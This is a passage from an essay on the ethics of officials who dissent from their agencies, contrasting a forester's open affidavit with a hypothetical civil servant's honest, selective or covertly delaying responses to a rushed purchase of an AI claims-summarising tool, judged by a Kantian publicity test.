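In October 1974 Ferguson inspected the trails. He concluded that they violated the agency's own standards and a presidential order, and that Girton had paid for them with $34,000 meant for routine maintenance. He told a local newspaper that he was "professionally sick". When the League sued, he signed an affidavit for it, saying he was torn between his duty to citizens and the rule against helping the government's opponents. Within a week the court halted the project.

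The Forest Service ordered Ferguson to move to Milwaukee. When he refused, it suspended and then dismissed him, 18 months before he could have retired. It restored his pension after his appeal hearing opened in December 1976, and later dropped the motorcycle policy.

The affidavit achieved more than the hidden appeal, probably partly because a judge could see that an experienced forester was openly risking his job to give evidence. It also helped that he was accusing the agency of breaking the law. An official who merely thought a lawful policy unwise would have had a much weaker case. Girton had a fair complaint, since he could hardly prepare a confidential defence while a senior member of his staff supported the other side. O'Leary relies heavily on Ferguson's account and clearly admires him, so Girton's reasons may have been better than they look.

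Devotion to an agency's mission does not always make officials obedient. Ferguson rebelled because he thought the agency existed to protect the forest. Many of his colleagues shared his objections to motorcycles, which Girton had dismissed as one man's opinion. In a regional survey, 63% of the staff who answered the question wanted to ban off-road vehicles from the forests. *Leading with dissent* (Cox, 2025) suggests that managers can reduce the risk of guerrilla government by encouraging dissent and listening to it, which Girton could have done with little effort.

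### A request to buy faster

Suppose Beth gets the job at the benefits department. She wants the government to test AI systems more strictly. Her minister asks her to speed up the purchase of an AI tool that summarises medical evidence for the staff who decide claims. The department decides 3,000 claims a month, and the tool should let staff decide each one two weeks sooner. Every month of delay therefore adds 6,000 weeks to claimants' total waiting time.

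Her first option is to advise the minister honestly. She tells him that running the legal and security checks at the same time would cut the purchase time from ten months to four. She also recommends a three-week test on old claims to find out whether the summaries leave out evidence. She says the test would make claimants wait a little over 4,000 more weeks in total. She mentions that she favours stricter testing in general, so he can discount her advice. If he refuses the test and the purchase is lawful, she buys the tool.

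She could instead give selective advice. Eleven local councils have tried similar tools, with good results in nine and bad results in two. Her note describes only the two failures, though every sentence in it is true.

Or she could agree to hurry and then quietly delay by sending the contract for another legal review and waiting for a committee that meets four times a year. If this takes six months, claimants wait an extra 36,000 weeks in total. The delay doesn't improve safety, because nobody is testing the tool while the contract waits.

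To pass a publicity test, Beth must be able to explain her conduct, and her reasons for it, to the minister and to the public. Immanuel Kant argued similarly in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. Beth's honest advice passes easily. Quiet delay fails because it works only while the minister doesn't know about it, and Beth would also struggle to explain it to a claimant who was behind on the rent. The delay also breaks the British rule against frustrating a decision.

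Selective advice is harder to judge because every adviser has to leave things out. Beth could test her note by imagining the full list of eleven councils stapled to it. If the minister would feel misled when he read the list, the note fails the test.

The test applies to conduct, so it doesn't require an official to publish every fact. An evaluator who withholds a method for making a weapon can explain why without revealing the method.

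It can also miss self-deception. Elster agrees that nobody in a public debate can defend a policy just by saying it suits them, but he points out that people often come to believe the policy that suits them is the only way to promote the common good. Beth may persuade herself that another legal review would protect claimants. She could check by asking whether she would want the same review for ordinary software with the same error rate.

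Sometimes an official can justify his actions to only one of the two audiences, as Ferguson could defend his affidavit to the public but not to Girton. Failing to satisfy a superior matters little when the superior is breaking the law. But when the policy is lawful, an official who can justify her actions only to people who already share her cause has started campaigning from inside the office.

One advocate of influencing DOGE wrote that he did not mean manipulation or power-seeking. He said the dangers of AI were already being discussed publicly, and that encouraging governments to take them seriously was legitimate. That is a good defence of talking to DOGE's staff, since an outsider could have told them exactly what he wanted and why, but a weaker defence of joining them. To be equally open, a recruit would have had to tell the managers who hired him to cut spending that he had come to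 talk about AI.

### Mixed motives and bad missions

The obvious objection to asking for people like Ana is that few exist. Travis Moore of TechCongress told Roll Call that many technologists felt like "cogs in the wheels of their companies" and liked the idea of working on important problems close to decision-makers. Their motives are partly public spirit and partly ambition. If Gailmard and Patty are right, officials who care about policy are also the ones who become experts. An office that accepted only people with pure motives would lose most of its good applicants and encourage the rest to lie about why they applied.

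A fairer standard is whether Beth would do the job properly in a year when it did nothing for her standing in AI policy. Her manager can judge this from how she handles the dull tasks. If she fixes the payment system promptly and documents what she did, it hardly matters that she also hopes to advise on AI policy.

Some effective altruists have argued that their movement undervalues government careers in general, because government affects housing, global health and farm animals as well as AI, and agencies control budgets far larger than private giving. This view comes closer to valuing public service for itself, but it still treats agencies mainly as a means to the movement's goals. It may nonetheless produce better officials than a concern with AI alone, since someone who cares about many of an agency's tasks has more reason to do them well than someone who is waiting for a chance to work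 on AI.

The more serious objection is that the value of doing a job well depends on the value of the job. Suppose the minister wants the tool because it will miss evidence and so reject valid claims. Beth's efficiency would then harm people sooner, and she would share some responsibility for the harm. The democratic argument doesn't help much here, because a cruel policy can be lawful. It is a reason for her not to sabotage the purchase in secret, but not a reason to stay and make it succeed.

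Before she applies, Beth should therefore look at what the agency does on an ordinary day. If she would be glad to see someone else do that work well, she can do it honestly even if she never gets a chance to influence AI policy.
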